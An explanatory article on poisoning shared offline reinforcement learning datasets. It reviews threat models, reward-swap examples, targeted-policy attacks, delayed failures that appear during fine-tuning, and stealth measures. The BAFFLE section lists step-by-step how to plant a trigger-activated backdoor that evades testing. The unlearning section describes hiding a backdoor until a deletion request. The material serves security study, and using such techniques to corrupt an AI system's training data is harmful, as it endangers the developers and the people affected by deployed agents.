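# Malicious data providers and the poisoning of shared offline reinforcement learning datasets

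## What is a shared offline reinforcement learning dataset, and who can tamper with it?

Offline reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying actions in its environment during training. It suits tasks where practice is expensive or dangerous, such as driving, robotics and medical treatment. Recording the experience is also expensive, so developers often train on datasets that other people have recorded and published. Some sites that host these datasets accept uploads from almost anyone.

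A malicious data provider is someone who contributes to, processes or republishes a shared dataset and alters part of it to harm the agents (the programs that choose actions) that developers later train on it. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) described the current form of the threat in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and reported that changing one per cent of a dataset could severely degrade the agent's performance.

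### What one row holds

In one reinforcement learning task, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forwards. Many times a second, its control program reads the robot's state, which consists of the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints, and how fast each part is moving. The program then picks an action, which is a set of six torques, one per joint. The simulator moves the robot into a new state and returns a reward, a number that is higher when the robot goes forward quickly and stays upright. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, which lasts from the start of an attempt until the robot falls or time runs out. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

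Each recorded step is a transition, and a dataset is a long list of them. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write a transition as (s, a, r, s′), for state, action, reward and next state. An invented example for the walker is a torso 1.21 m up and moving at 2.0 m/s, 40% torque at the right hip, a reward of 3.0, and a torso now 1.20 m up and moving at 2.1 m/s. The transitions of one episode, in order, make up a trajectory.

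*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library whose format stores observations, actions and rewards by episode, with separate flags for a true ending, such as the robot falling, and for a time limit. The flags also affect learning, because an algorithm that mistakes a time limit for a true ending gets its value estimates wrong. All of this data is stored as plain numbers, and a careful forgery has the same form as a genuine recording.

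### Why a false record stays false

Many algorithms work by estimating Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. For each row, training pushes the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The gap between the current estimate and this target is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The recorded reward goes straight into the target. And because each target also contains the estimate for the following state, a false reward shifts the estimates for the steps that lead up to it as well.

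Ma and colleagues use a dataset small enough to check by hand. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Its four rows cover every combination, and staying gives a reward of 1 while moving gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the learner stays. If someone swaps the rewards in the file, moving forever appears to be worth 10, and staying once and then moving appears to be worth 9. The learner then moves forever and receives no reward in the real environment. An online learner, which gathers its own experience as it trains, would move, receive a reward of 0 and revise its estimate. The offline learner has only the four rows, which are consistent with one another, so it cannot detect the swap.

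In a dataset of a million rows, honest records of similar situations can outweigh a false one. That protection is weakest where similar records are few, and offline learning often leads to such situations. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy must at some point act differently, and it then encounters states and actions that the data barely represent, a mismatch called distribution shift.

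They illustrate the problem with a known bound. Suppose a learner imitates correct actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in its data. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner could visit new states during training and get the correct actions for them, the guarantee would improve to Hε. Ignoring constants, the worst case for ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000 is 1,000 mistakes, one at every step, under the first guarantee and a single mistake under the second. One wrong step can put the walker in a posture that appears nowhere in the data. Nothing guarantees its behaviour there, so the errors can continue until the episode ends.

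All of this happens even with honest data. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states and actions that the learned policy will encounter. In 2020, Levine and colleagues knew of no useful condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy, so developers had no general test for whether coverage was sufficient. Thin coverage also gives an attacker an opportunity. The rows that show a walker recovering from a stumble may be a tiny share of the dataset, but they are nearly all the policy has to learn recovery from.

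### The algorithms and the benchmark

Most offline algorithms deal with distribution shift by staying close to the data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates methods that tie the learned policy to the recorded behaviour from methods that estimate future rewards pessimistically. Five algorithms recur in this field:

- Behavioural cloning (BC) copies the recorded action for each state and ignores rewards.
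- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) takes the highest-valued action among those that resemble recorded ones.
- Bootstrapping error reduction (BEAR) may favour some recorded actions over others, but keeps the policy within the range of actions that the data contain.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) marks down the estimated value of actions that are missing from the data.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values from recorded actions only, without ever evaluating an unrecorded one.

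This caution helps when honest data has gaps, but it helps much less when the data contains false rows, because the algorithm treats those rows as part of the behaviour it should stay close to.

Researchers usually test both algorithms and attacks on D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that provides a fixed dataset and a simulator for each task. They train a policy on the dataset and measure its return in the simulator. For the "medium" walking and running datasets, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of the half-trained policy. The "medium-expert" versions add a million steps of expert data. Zhou and colleagues use the medium datasets for three robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator (Walker2D, Hopper and Half-Cheetah), with a million steps each. They also use Carla-Lane, a 100,000-step dataset for a task in which a car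 has to keep to its lane. The driving agent receives 48 × 48-pixel images from the driver's viewpoint and controls throttle, steering and brake.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) reports that the medium Half-Cheetah file contains 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 transitions each, so one per cent of the file is 10,000 transitions, or ten complete trajectories.

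D4RL is a fixed release rather than a crowd-sourced collection, and Younis and colleagues point out that it gives users no way to make their own datasets in the same format. An experiment that poisons D4RL therefore tests how altered data affect an agent, but not whether an outsider could get such data into a collection.

### From recorder to deployed agent

Data pass through several hands before an agent acts on them. One person or organisation may fill more than one of these roles.

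| Stage | Ordinary work | Where tampering could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Runs the robot or simulator and logs each step | Any value, before anyone else has a copy to compare |
| Uploader | Publishes the files with a description | The files, and the account of who made them and how |
| Processor | Cleans, converts, merges or republishes other people's data | Any value in the new copy, though the originals may still be online |
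| Host | Stores and serves the files | Any stored file |
| Developer | Downloads data, mixes sources, trains and tests | Everything, but the developer is the intended victim |
| Deployed agent | Acts in the world | Its live inputs only; the training data are out of reach |

Uploading takes little effort by design. With Minari, one command publishes a dataset and another merges several into one. The only mandatory descriptive fields are an identifier, the number of episodes and the number of steps, and the software fills in the last two. The author's name and the link to the generating code are optional. Three widely used training libraries load Minari datasets directly.

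People who process a shared dataset have at least as much power to tamper with it as those who upload data, but they get less attention. Version 0.4.0 of *LeRobot*, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, added tools to delete chosen episodes, split datasets, and add or remove data fields. These tools are meant for ordinary maintenance, but a dishonest maintainer could use them too. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) released 3,718 real-robot episodes in two repositories, put the same episodes in a third repository in another format, and submitted them to a separate project. A developer who uses any of these copies depends on whoever prepared it.

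The main host for this material is the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for models and datasets. It handles versions, documentation and access, but Younis and colleagues note that it does not represent reinforcement learning episodes or environments. The Hub therefore treats a file with nonsensical rewards like any other file.

Developers receive the dataset last, and they may have trouble seeing that anything is wrong with it. A benchmark supplies a simulator for testing. But Fu and colleagues observe that in medicine or recommendation systems, a trustworthy test needs either the real system or statistical estimates from logged data, and in 2020 they judged those estimates not yet reliable enough.

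### How open the collections are

Strangers routinely contribute robot data. Hugging Face says LeRobot, its robotics library, aims to let everyone contribute to shared datasets and benefit from them. In *LeRobot*, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) counted more than 16,000 datasets in the library's format, from over 2,200 contributors, by September 2025. Contributors can buy a suitable robot arm for about €225. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the number of robotics datasets across its whole Hub grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, making robotics the site's largest dataset category.

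Counting datasets overstates small contributors' share of the data, though. In Cadene and colleagues' table, the two cheap arms that hobbyists favour account for about 9,100 datasets but only about 137,000 episodes. The Panda, a research arm, accounts for 588 datasets and about 927,000 episodes.

Developers usually use pools that someone has already gathered and cleaned, rather than taking thousands of small uploads one by one. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, cite one LeRobot community pool of 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes. A newer pool, Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, holds 791 datasets from 235 contributors, with 50,622 episodes and about 250 hours of recording. The most prolific contributor supplied 57 of the datasets (7.2%), and the top ten supplied about a third.

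The cleaning of that pool is a detailed example of a processor's work. The team began with 851 datasets, removed some for missing video files and others for incompatible data types, repaired 16 failed conversions, and worked around mismatched camera counts and timestamps. Each of these problems either crashes training or visibly disrupts it. The team lists no step for checking whether the recorded actions are the ones the robot took.

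Model developers use pooled data. For example, *RoboJEPA* (2026), which trains predictive models of robot behaviour, uses a mixture of about 2.87 million trajectories, of which 21,500 (roughly 0.75%) come from LeRobot.

The threat as usually stated does not fully fit this community material, because much of it has no rewards to falsify. Most of it consists of demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by hand, and developers mainly use it for behavioural cloning. One exception is *Rollout then Recycle*, which gives a reward of 1 at the end of each successful episode and 0 everywhere else. Minari is much closer to textbook offline reinforcement learning, with 338 hosted datasets and 55 million steps, nearly all with rewards. But the project's own team recorded, regenerated or converted the collections that Younis and colleagues describe, and outside contributions are mostly a plan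 for growth. Open contribution at scale is therefore well documented for demonstrations. Contributing data with rewards is technically easy, but there is much less evidence that many strangers do it.

### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's privileges (what the attacker can do), goal and knowledge. Zhou and colleagues begin theirs with a premise about how data are shared, then describe each of these three in turn.

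The attack assumes that anyone can share experience data and that developers train on it to avoid collecting their own. The attacker is a data provider or processor who can alter part of the dataset but must keep the changes small to avoid detection. The attacker's goal is to make the trained agent collect as little reward as possible, or even incur penalties. The attacker needs no expertise in robotics or driving, but can privately train an agent beforehand and use it to make estimates. This agent is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the developer's model, which the attacker doesn't know.

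The pieces fit together as an optimisation problem. Let D be the clean dataset with N transitions, D* the poisoned version, and J(D*) the expected return of the policy that the developer's algorithm learns from D*. The attacker looks for the D* that makes J(D*) as small as possible, within two limits:

- at most ρN transitions differ between D and D*;
- in each altered transition, the change δ obeys ‖δₛ‖ < η‖s‖ for the state and ‖δₐ‖ < η‖a‖ for the action, where ‖·‖ means the largest absolute value in the list of numbers.

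Here, the poisoning rate ρ is the share of the whole dataset that the attacker alters. The perturbation magnitude η is how far a value may move relative to the size of the original. Zhou and colleagues test ρ from 1% to 20% and mostly set η to 0.05, so if the largest number in a state is 4, every number in it must move by less than 0.2. Data access is the share of the dataset that the attacker can read or change, whether or not the attacker changes it. Zhou and colleagues vary it from the whole dataset down to 1%.

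The basic model of an attacker who edits a fixed training set before learning begins, and tries to keep the edits small, comes from Ma and colleagues. Their attacker reads the entire dataset, knows exactly how the learner turns data into a policy, changes only rewards, and wants the learner to adopt one particular policy. The attacker that Zhou and colleagues describe doesn't know the learning algorithm, edits states and actions instead of rewards, and is satisfied with any bad policy.

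The open-source setting comes largely from *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022). In *BAFFLE*, anyone who can alter and publish a dataset, including its maintainers, is a possible attacker, and the attacker needs no access to the environment. The paper follows the poisoned file through download, training, possible fine-tuning on other data, testing and deployment. The attack plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears, so somebody has to show the trigger to the deployed agent. Zhou and colleagues consider this a demanding precondition and do without it, so their attacker has nothing left to do after uploading the dataset.

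### Neighbouring attacks, and the lack of a known case

Three other kinds of attack on reinforcement learning resemble this one. In an attack on a live environment, the adversary interferes while an online agent is training, for example by changing the rewards it receives. These attacks typically need real-time access to the agent's observations or training parameters, and offline training has no live interaction between agent and environment to interfere with.

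Unlike an attacker who alters the training code, a malicious data provider leaves the learning procedure unchanged. A developer can therefore write and audit all of the software and still train a damaged agent.

An attacker who alters a deployed agent's inputs can change its actions without changing its policy. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an attacker changes pixels on the screen of the video game Pong, and the agent playing it moves down instead of up. The agent plays normally again once the pixels are restored. Poisoning changes the policy itself, so the damage remains after the attacker has gone. A backdoor attack combines the two methods by poisoning the training data and later altering the agent's input.

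The works arguing that this threat is real document no actual incidents. Zhou and colleagues poison benchmark data themselves. Bühler and Schutera, who write about community robot data, poison their own recordings of a robot arm picking up a Lego brick, and they cite no case of anyone doing this to a public robot dataset. Their closest example from outside a laboratory involves the chatbot Grok and malicious text seeded across the internet.

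That silence is only weak reassurance, because a poisoned agent could easily pass for an ordinary failure. When Younis and colleagues trained standard algorithms on their simulated hammering task, behavioural cloning scored 131.5 on the expert data, on a scale where 100 is expert level. CQL scored 0.3 on the same data, which nobody had tampered with. A developer who gets a result like that will check the settings long before suspecting the data.

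## What could the attacker want the trained agent to do?

A developer can notice poisoning before an agent goes into use by inspecting the data or by testing the trained agent. An attack has stealth of data if the altered rows are hard to tell from honest ones, and stealth of effect if the trained agent performs normally in the developer's tests. An attack can have the first without the second, because rows that look ordinary may still produce an agent that fails immediately. Whether an attacker needs stealth of effect, or can get it, depends mostly on the attacker's goal.

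*COPA* (2022), a paper on provable defences, describes the two goals of early poisoning work as forcing the agent to learn a particular policy and minimising its reward. Later attackers also tried to plant backdoors or cause failures that appear only when the developer trains the agent further.

### A general fall in return

The simplest goal is to make the agent as bad as possible at its task. Zhou and colleagues adopt this goal, as does *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The attack in the 2024 paper alters only rewards and aims to produce a dataset from which no normally efficient algorithm can learn a good policy. An attacker with this goal does not care how the agent fails, so a walking robot could fall over, stand still or walk backwards.

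Gong and colleagues trained agents to earn as little reward as possible, which gives some idea of how badly an agent can perform. On Walker2D, their worst agent had a return of 137, compared with 3,596 for the best ordinary agent. On Half-Cheetah, where a robot can lose reward by running backwards, the returns were −374 and 4,706.

By that measure, the poisoned agents in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues do very badly. After the attack altered 1% of the Walker2D data, the return of an agent trained with CQL fell from 3,132 to 438, about nine-tenths of the way to 137. On Half-Cheetah, the CQL agent's return fell from 4,822 to 626, which is poor but far above the return from running backwards. The attack's stated goal includes making agents incur penalties, but no average return in the main results is below zero.

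Zhou and colleagues ran each agent for 50 episodes. A developer who ran the same test would easily notice the failure, because the robot barely walks.

### A policy of the attacker's choosing

An attacker may instead want the agent to do something specific, such as take a particular route. Ma and colleagues study this goal and ask how little an attacker must change to achieve it.

Their main learner works in two steps. It estimates from the dataset where each action leads and what reward it brings on average, then computes the policy that would be best if those estimates were right. The attacker edits only the rewards. If π† is the target policy, its action must beat every alternative in every state by a margin ε:

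Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every state s and every other action a

The margin rules out ties, so the learner cannot end up with a different, equally good policy. Among all the reward lists r that satisfy the condition, the attacker picks the one closest to the original list r⁰. One measure of closeness is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Ma and colleagues prove that there are always rewards that will make the learner adopt the target policy. Once the learner's estimates of where actions lead are fixed, each table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards. The attacker can therefore choose Q-values that favour the target policy and calculate the rewards that produce them. The problem is also convex, meaning that any local minimum is a global minimum, so standard software can find the smallest change to the rewards that achieves the attacker's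 goal.

A one-state example shows what determines how much the attacker must change the recorded rewards. Suppose two actions, A and B, both lead back to the same state. The future is then worth the same after either action, so only the average recorded reward matters. A averages 1.0 and B averages 0.6, so a learner trained on the unaltered data picks A. If the attacker wants B to win by 0.1, the two averages must move by 0.5 in total, with 0.4 to close the gap and 0.1 for the margin.

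The attacker can lower A's average, raise B's, or do some of each. Ma and colleagues show that shifting every reward recorded for the same state and action by the same amount is always among the cheapest options. With n_A samples of A and n_B samples of B, lowering A's rewards by x and raising B's by 0.5 − x has an L2 cost of

√(n_A · x² + n_B · (0.5 − x)²)

This is smallest when x = 0.5 · n_B / (n_A + n_B), which gives a cost of 0.5 · √(n_A · n_B / (n_A + n_B)).

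| Samples of A | Samples of B | Change to each A reward | Change to each B reward | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 3.54 |
| 100 | 1 | −0.005 | +0.495 | 0.50 |

Rarely recorded actions take less tampering to falsify. If B appears only once, for example, the attack takes about one-seventh as much, because that single row determines B's whole average.

Whether B's rarity helps the attacker depends on how one measures the changes to the rewards, though. The lone B reward moves by 0.495, almost twice as far as any reward in the balanced case, so a check on the largest single change would find it more easily. An attacker who wanted to keep the largest change small would have to move rewards by 0.25 in both cases, and B's rarity would not help. In robot data, states almost never repeat exactly, so the relevant count is roughly how many similar rows the learner averages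 over.

For datasets with many states, Ma and colleagues prove limits on the L2 cost:

½(1 − γ) · Δ · √n_min ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · Δ · √T

Here T is the number of rows, and n_min is the number of samples of the rarest state-action pair. Δ measures how far the target action falls short of the best alternative in the state where that gap is largest, plus the margin. The limits are loose, placing the cost only between 0.25 and 6.72 in the balanced example with γ = 0.9. But they show that the cost rises in proportion to Δ, so an almost-optimal target policy can be installed at low cost.

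The experiments are small. In one, a learner has 400 recorded steps from a simulated vehicle under random control. Trained on unpoisoned data, it drives the vehicle to the point (0, 0), but the attacker makes it stop near (0, 1) instead. The change to the rewards has an L2 norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. Per row, that is a typical change of about 0.04 to rewards with a typical size of about 5.6. In another test, an agent in a grid can take a nearby exit worth 1 or a distant exit worth 2, and each step subtracts 1. The agent normally takes the nearby exit, but the attacker makes it walk to the distant one with a change of 0.38 to rewards with an original norm of 11.09. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists later attacks on groups of agents that learn together.

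A developer who watched the poisoned vehicle would see it drive smoothly to a stop, and would notice the mistake if they knew where it was supposed to stop. Scoring the agent with the true reward would also reveal the mistake, since a vehicle parked at (0, 1) receives a penalty of 0.5 at every step and one parked at (0, 0) receives almost none. But if the developer used a reward estimate learned from the same poisoned file, the agent would look optimal, because the attacker chose the rewards in that file to make its behavior optimal.

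If the test is trustworthy, the visible damage depends on how much true reward the target policy loses. The attacker chooses the target, and the policies that lose the least reward generally also require the least poisoning to install. This suits an attacker who gains from a particular behaviour much better than one who just wants to do harm.

### A backdoor

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the agent to behave normally until the trigger appears. In the attack Gong and colleagues describe, the attacker then wants the agent to act as if it were trying to fail.

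The obvious way to plant one does not work well. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to some recorded states and lowers their rewards. The agent then learns to avoid the recorded action when the trigger appears, but it may switch to another perfectly good action. The attacker has to supply a bad action and make it attractive. Searching the file for bad actions does not help much either, because the policies that recorded the data were usually reasonable ones. The BAFFLE attack gets around this as follows:

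1. Train an agent on the dataset with the objective reversed, so that it minimises its return. This needs only the file and ordinary offline learning software.
2. Select some rows at random and replace each recorded action with the one that the return-minimising agent would take.
3. Add the trigger to the states in those rows. For the robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. For the car, it is a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the top-left corner of the camera image.
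4. Give each altered row a reward at the 75th percentile of the dataset. That is high enough to make the bad action attractive, while a large number of extreme rewards would look suspicious.

The experiments cover four tasks and nine algorithms, with 10% of each dataset altered. To compare tasks, Gong and colleagues rescale the returns so that the return-minimising agent scores 0 and the best clean agent scores 1. For example, the poisoned CQL agent on Walker2D has a return of 3,507 without the trigger and 1,656 with it, a loss of 54.9% on this scale. The table gives averages over the nine algorithms.

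| Task | Best clean return | Return-minimising agent | Loss without trigger | Loss with 20 triggered steps in a row | Loss with about 20 triggered steps spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 252 | 9.6% | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,706 | −374 | 0.3% | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| Walker2D | 3,596 | 137 | 3.0% | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 440 | −143 | 0.7% | 47.4% | 20.1% |

Without the trigger, the average loss in performance over the four tasks is 3.4%, which most developers would put down to chance. The 9.6% loss in Hopper is due in large part to one algorithm, BEAR, which lost about 35% there and is known to give erratic results on that task. Higher poisoning rates did more harm to untriggered performance, so Gong and colleagues chose a rate of 10%.

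Twenty triggered steps are a small part of an episode, which lasts 1,000 steps for the robots and about 200 for the car. They do far more damage when they are consecutive than when they are spread out. A plausible reason is that a robot can recover from one bad action but not from twenty in a row.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the trigger could confuse agents without a backdoor by showing it to clean agents once every 20 steps. The clean agents lost 3.3%, while poisoned agents under the same schedule lost 27.4%, so most of the damage comes from the poisoning. They did not report the same test for a trigger shown 20 steps in a row, the schedule that produced the headline losses.

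The 47% average loss in the driving task may overstate the attack's effect, because several of the nine algorithms had barely learned to drive even without the trigger. One of them, an offline version of soft actor-critic (SAC), had an untriggered return of −16, and its fall to −135 counts as a 94% loss. The three algorithms that drove well, with returns of 400 or more, lost 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%. Their average loss was 27%, which is still a real effect.

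*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier backdoors struggle against cautious algorithms such as CQL. The BAFFLE results only partly support this. With 20 triggered steps, CQL agents lost 49.5% on average, which is less than most of the others lost but still substantial. Zhao and colleagues choose more carefully which rows to poison and which bad actions to insert, and report that this works against cautious algorithms with 5% of the data poisoned.

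A backdoor does not need rewards. Behavioural cloning copies the bad action that the data pairs with the trigger, and its performance fell by 59.9% on average in the BAFFLE experiments. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, plant backdoors in demonstration datasets that contain no rewards.

So ordinary testing would not reveal a backdoor, and Gong and colleagues also report that standard detectors mostly fail to find it and further training on clean data mostly fails to remove it. However, someone must show the trigger to the deployed agent. They suggest a small sign by the road, but their experiment puts the patch in a fixed corner of the image, and a real sign would move across the image as the car approached. The robot trigger is harder still to deliver, because the attacker has to change velocity readings inside the machine.

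Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, consider delivering the trigger through printed markers, false GPS signals or tampering with individual sensors. They note that redundant sensors and checks for physically inconsistent readings make all of these harder. They reasonably regard uploading poisoned data as the more practical part of the attack, but the upload does nothing until the trigger reaches the agent, so a backdoor may be useless to an attacker who never comes near the deployed system.

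### A failure that comes with later training

Many developers train an agent offline and then fine-tune it, which means training it further online. *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL* (Yu, Kang and Zhang, 2024) describes an attack on this process. The attack aims to produce an agent that looks sound at the end of offline training but fails when fine-tuning begins. The attacker does not need to show the agent any special input.

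The attack works because a policy depends on how actions rank, not on their exact values. In the researchers' example, there are eleven possible actions, and the data cover only three of them. If poisoning makes the agent overestimate all eleven by the same amount, the ranking does not change, so the agent still chooses well and passes its test. Once fine-tuning starts, the agent tries its highest-ranked actions, receives the true rewards, and lowers its estimates for those actions. Its estimates for the untried actions are still too high, so these now rank highest. The agent starts trying them, and its return falls until it has corrected those estimates too.

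In practice, an attacker can influence the agent's value estimates only by editing the rewards. Yu and colleagues therefore train a surrogate agent and search for reward changes that inflate its value estimates for randomly chosen actions while keeping its policy close to the one CQL would normally learn.

They submitted an earlier draft under the title *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, which gives results for four tasks, averaged over five runs each. The agents train offline with CQL and online with another algorithm. In all four tasks, the poisoned agents perform about as well as clean ones during offline training. The drops in fine-tuning vary:

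- In Frozen Lake, a small grid game with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the return falls from 0.65 to 0.3. Here the attacker could alter every reward in the dataset, by 0.1 on average.
- In Hopper, with 2% of the rows altered, it falls from about 3,000 to 2,600.
- In Walker2D, also at 2%, it falls from about 3,800 to 2,500, while clean agents fluctuate between 3,200 and 4,000.
- Half-Cheetah also shows a drop at 2%.

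The attack lowered the return on Hopper by only 13%, while an attacker with full access to the developer's model could have pushed it down to about 2,000. The individual changes are large for rewards that range from 0 to 6, since the attacker could move a reward by as much as 5, and by 4 on average over the altered rows. So the attack has good stealth of effect, but a simple check on the range of the rewards might find some of the altered rows.

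Yu and colleagues accept that a poisoned agent will eventually recover with enough clean online experience, so their attacker tries to make the initial drop in performance as deep and as long as possible. The drop wastes computing time if the developer fine-tunes in a simulator, but it matters much more if the agent is learning on a real road or with real patients. Developers may well not recognise the drop as an attack, because agents trained on honest data also often get worse at first when they move from offline to online learning.

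Wang and colleagues delay the failure another way, with requests to delete data. Privacy laws sometimes let people withdraw records they contributed, and a developer may then have to remove the influence of those records from a trained agent (unlearning). The attacker uploads two batches of trajectories that contain the same trigger. One batch pairs the trigger with bad actions and the other pairs it with the original good actions, both at high rewards. During training, the two batches largely cancel out. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the batch with the good actions, and the resulting agent responds to the trigger.

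Wang and colleagues tested this on two robot tasks with three algorithms, showing the trigger for up to ten steps in a row. In the clearest case, a Hopper agent trained with TD3+BC (an algorithm that combines value estimates with imitation), the trigger reduced return by 173 points before the deletion and 934 after it. When they deleted the same number of clean trajectories instead, the trigger reduced return by 244 points. Over all six combinations, the relative loss from the trigger rose by an average of 23.4 percentage points. The main results come from retraining the agent from scratch without the deleted data. A faster approximate method, tried in three of the cases, produced 69% to 91% of the same increase.

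The concealment is inconsistent. With IQL on Hopper, the trigger already reduced the return by 26% before any deletion, which Wang and colleagues count as a failure if the developer tolerates only a smaller drop. With BCQ on Walker2D, the return with the trigger fell only slightly after the deletion, from 1,822 to 1,777. The gap between triggered and untriggered returns opened mainly because the deletion improved the agent's untriggered return from 1,716 to 2,654. The attack also depends on the developer deleting one of a contributor's batches while keeping the other. It fails if deletion removes everything the contributor has uploaded.

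Where it works, though, even a developer who guessed the trigger and tested for it before release might find little wrong, and would have to repeat the test after every deletion. The attacker still has to show the agent the trigger eventually, so this version shares the main weakness of an ordinary backdoor.

### Would a test stop the simplest attack?

The two limits that Zhou and colleagues place on the attacker both concern the data. Their threat model doesn't require the trained agent to appear to work normally, so an attacker who aims for a general fall in return may produce an agent that barely walks. A developer who runs a few test episodes will not release that agent. The attacker will have wasted the developer's time and spoiled a dataset, but no bad agent will be deployed.

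Yu and colleagues raise this objection themselves, arguing that an attack on offline performance is less of a risk because the developer can detect the poor result. They go too far in applying this to earlier offline attacks in general, including BAFFLE, whose agents lose only 3.4% of their performance without the trigger. The objection is sound against attacks meant to lower performance in general, wherever the developer can test the agent.

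The usual reply is that people choose offline learning because they cannot easily test. In medicine, for example, *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that learning online would mean experimenting on people. A developer there may have to rely on off-policy evaluation, which produces statistical estimates from logged data, and Fu and colleagues judged those estimates unreliable. If the estimates come from the poisoned dataset, the attacker may have corrupted them as well. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) studies this problem.

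The reply is good for medicine, but the experiments do not test it. All four tasks that Zhou and colleagues use are simulated, so a developer could easily test the agent before release. Even where simulation is impossible, careful developers usually begin with a small supervised trial. A drop in performance of nearly nine-tenths would probably show up there, although the first patients or passengers might be harmed before developers noticed it.

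A developer can also learn from a test that the agent is bad, but not why. On clean Walker2D data, Zhou and colleagues got a return of 3,132 with CQL but 744 with behavioural cloning, so a low score may mean a poor choice of algorithm. The developer can compare the score with published ones if the dataset is a well-known benchmark, but there may be nothing to compare it with if the dataset is new and comes from a stranger. A score reduced by 10% or 20% could then easily pass as the best the data allow. An attacker who wanted the poisoned agent to reach the public would do better to aim for a loss of that size. Zhou and colleagues look for the largest loss they can cause rather than the largest that a developer would accept.

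## What must a stealthy attacker keep small, and does that hide the attack?

Researchers usually call a poisoning attack stealthy because some measure of its size is small. They use at least five such measures, and an attack can be small by one and large by another.

| Quantity | Definition | Who might notice a large value |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate, ρ | Altered rows as a share of all rows in the dataset | Someone who reads a sample of rows |
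| Perturbation magnitude, η | Largest change to a state or action, as a fraction of its largest entry | Someone who checks for extreme values |
| Total budget, C | Upper limit on Σε², where ε is the size of the change to each row | Someone who compares the file's averages and spreads with those of similar files |
| Statistical oddity | Distance between the distributions of honest and altered data | Someone with a good model of honest data |
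| Loss of normal performance | Fall in return when no trigger is present | Anyone who tests the agent |

An attacker who plants a backdoor or a delayed failure must keep the loss of normal performance small, while one who wants to lower return in general is trying to make that loss large.

A low poisoning rate gives an attacker only limited protection. If 1% of rows are false, someone who reads 100 rows at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one false row (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attack can still go unnoticed because the reader probably won't recognise the row as false. A low rate gives no protection against someone who still has the original file, because a single altered number makes the two copies differ.

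### How large is a five per cent change?

Zhou and colleagues' usual limit, η = 0.05, depends only on the largest number in a state. They say it keeps the changes to a small portion of the original values, which is true for the largest number but not necessarily for the others.

Suppose the walking robot's fastest joint turns at 4 radians per second, its torso leans forwards by 0.05 radians (about 3°), and the torso is 1.21 m up. The attacker may change each of these numbers by just under 0.2, so the lean can become anything from 9° backwards to 14° forwards, and the height anything from 1.01 m to 1.41 m. Each value is plausible on its own. But the simulator records a state roughly every hundredth of a second, and the robot cannot rise 20 cm in that time and drop back in the next row.

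The limit also depends on the units. If the file stored joint speeds in degrees per second, the largest entry would be 229 instead of 4, and the torso could move by 11 metres without breaking the rule. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much of the allowance their attack uses on the smaller entries, so the actual changes may be much smaller, but the 5% limit is still a poor guide to how strange an altered row looks.

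### Oddity is different from size

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, make this point about a different kind of attacker, one who alters what a deployed agent observes. They measure oddity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the distribution of honest data and Q the distribution under attack, then

KL(P‖Q) = the average, over data drawn from P, of log P − log Q

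When this is zero, no test can tell the two apart better than guessing.

Their smallest example is a world that starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise. The agent looks at the state and picks an action. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the agent's expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent now sees state 1 two-thirds of the time. The divergence is ⅓ ln 2, or about 0.23 per episode. After about 13 episodes, on average, what the agent saw would be 20 times as likely under the swapped proportions as under the honest ones.

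A more careful attacker always misreports state 1 but misreports state 2 only half the time. The agent then sees both states in their usual proportions, so counting them does not reveal the attack. The attack also does less damage, since the expected return is now 1/6 instead of 0.

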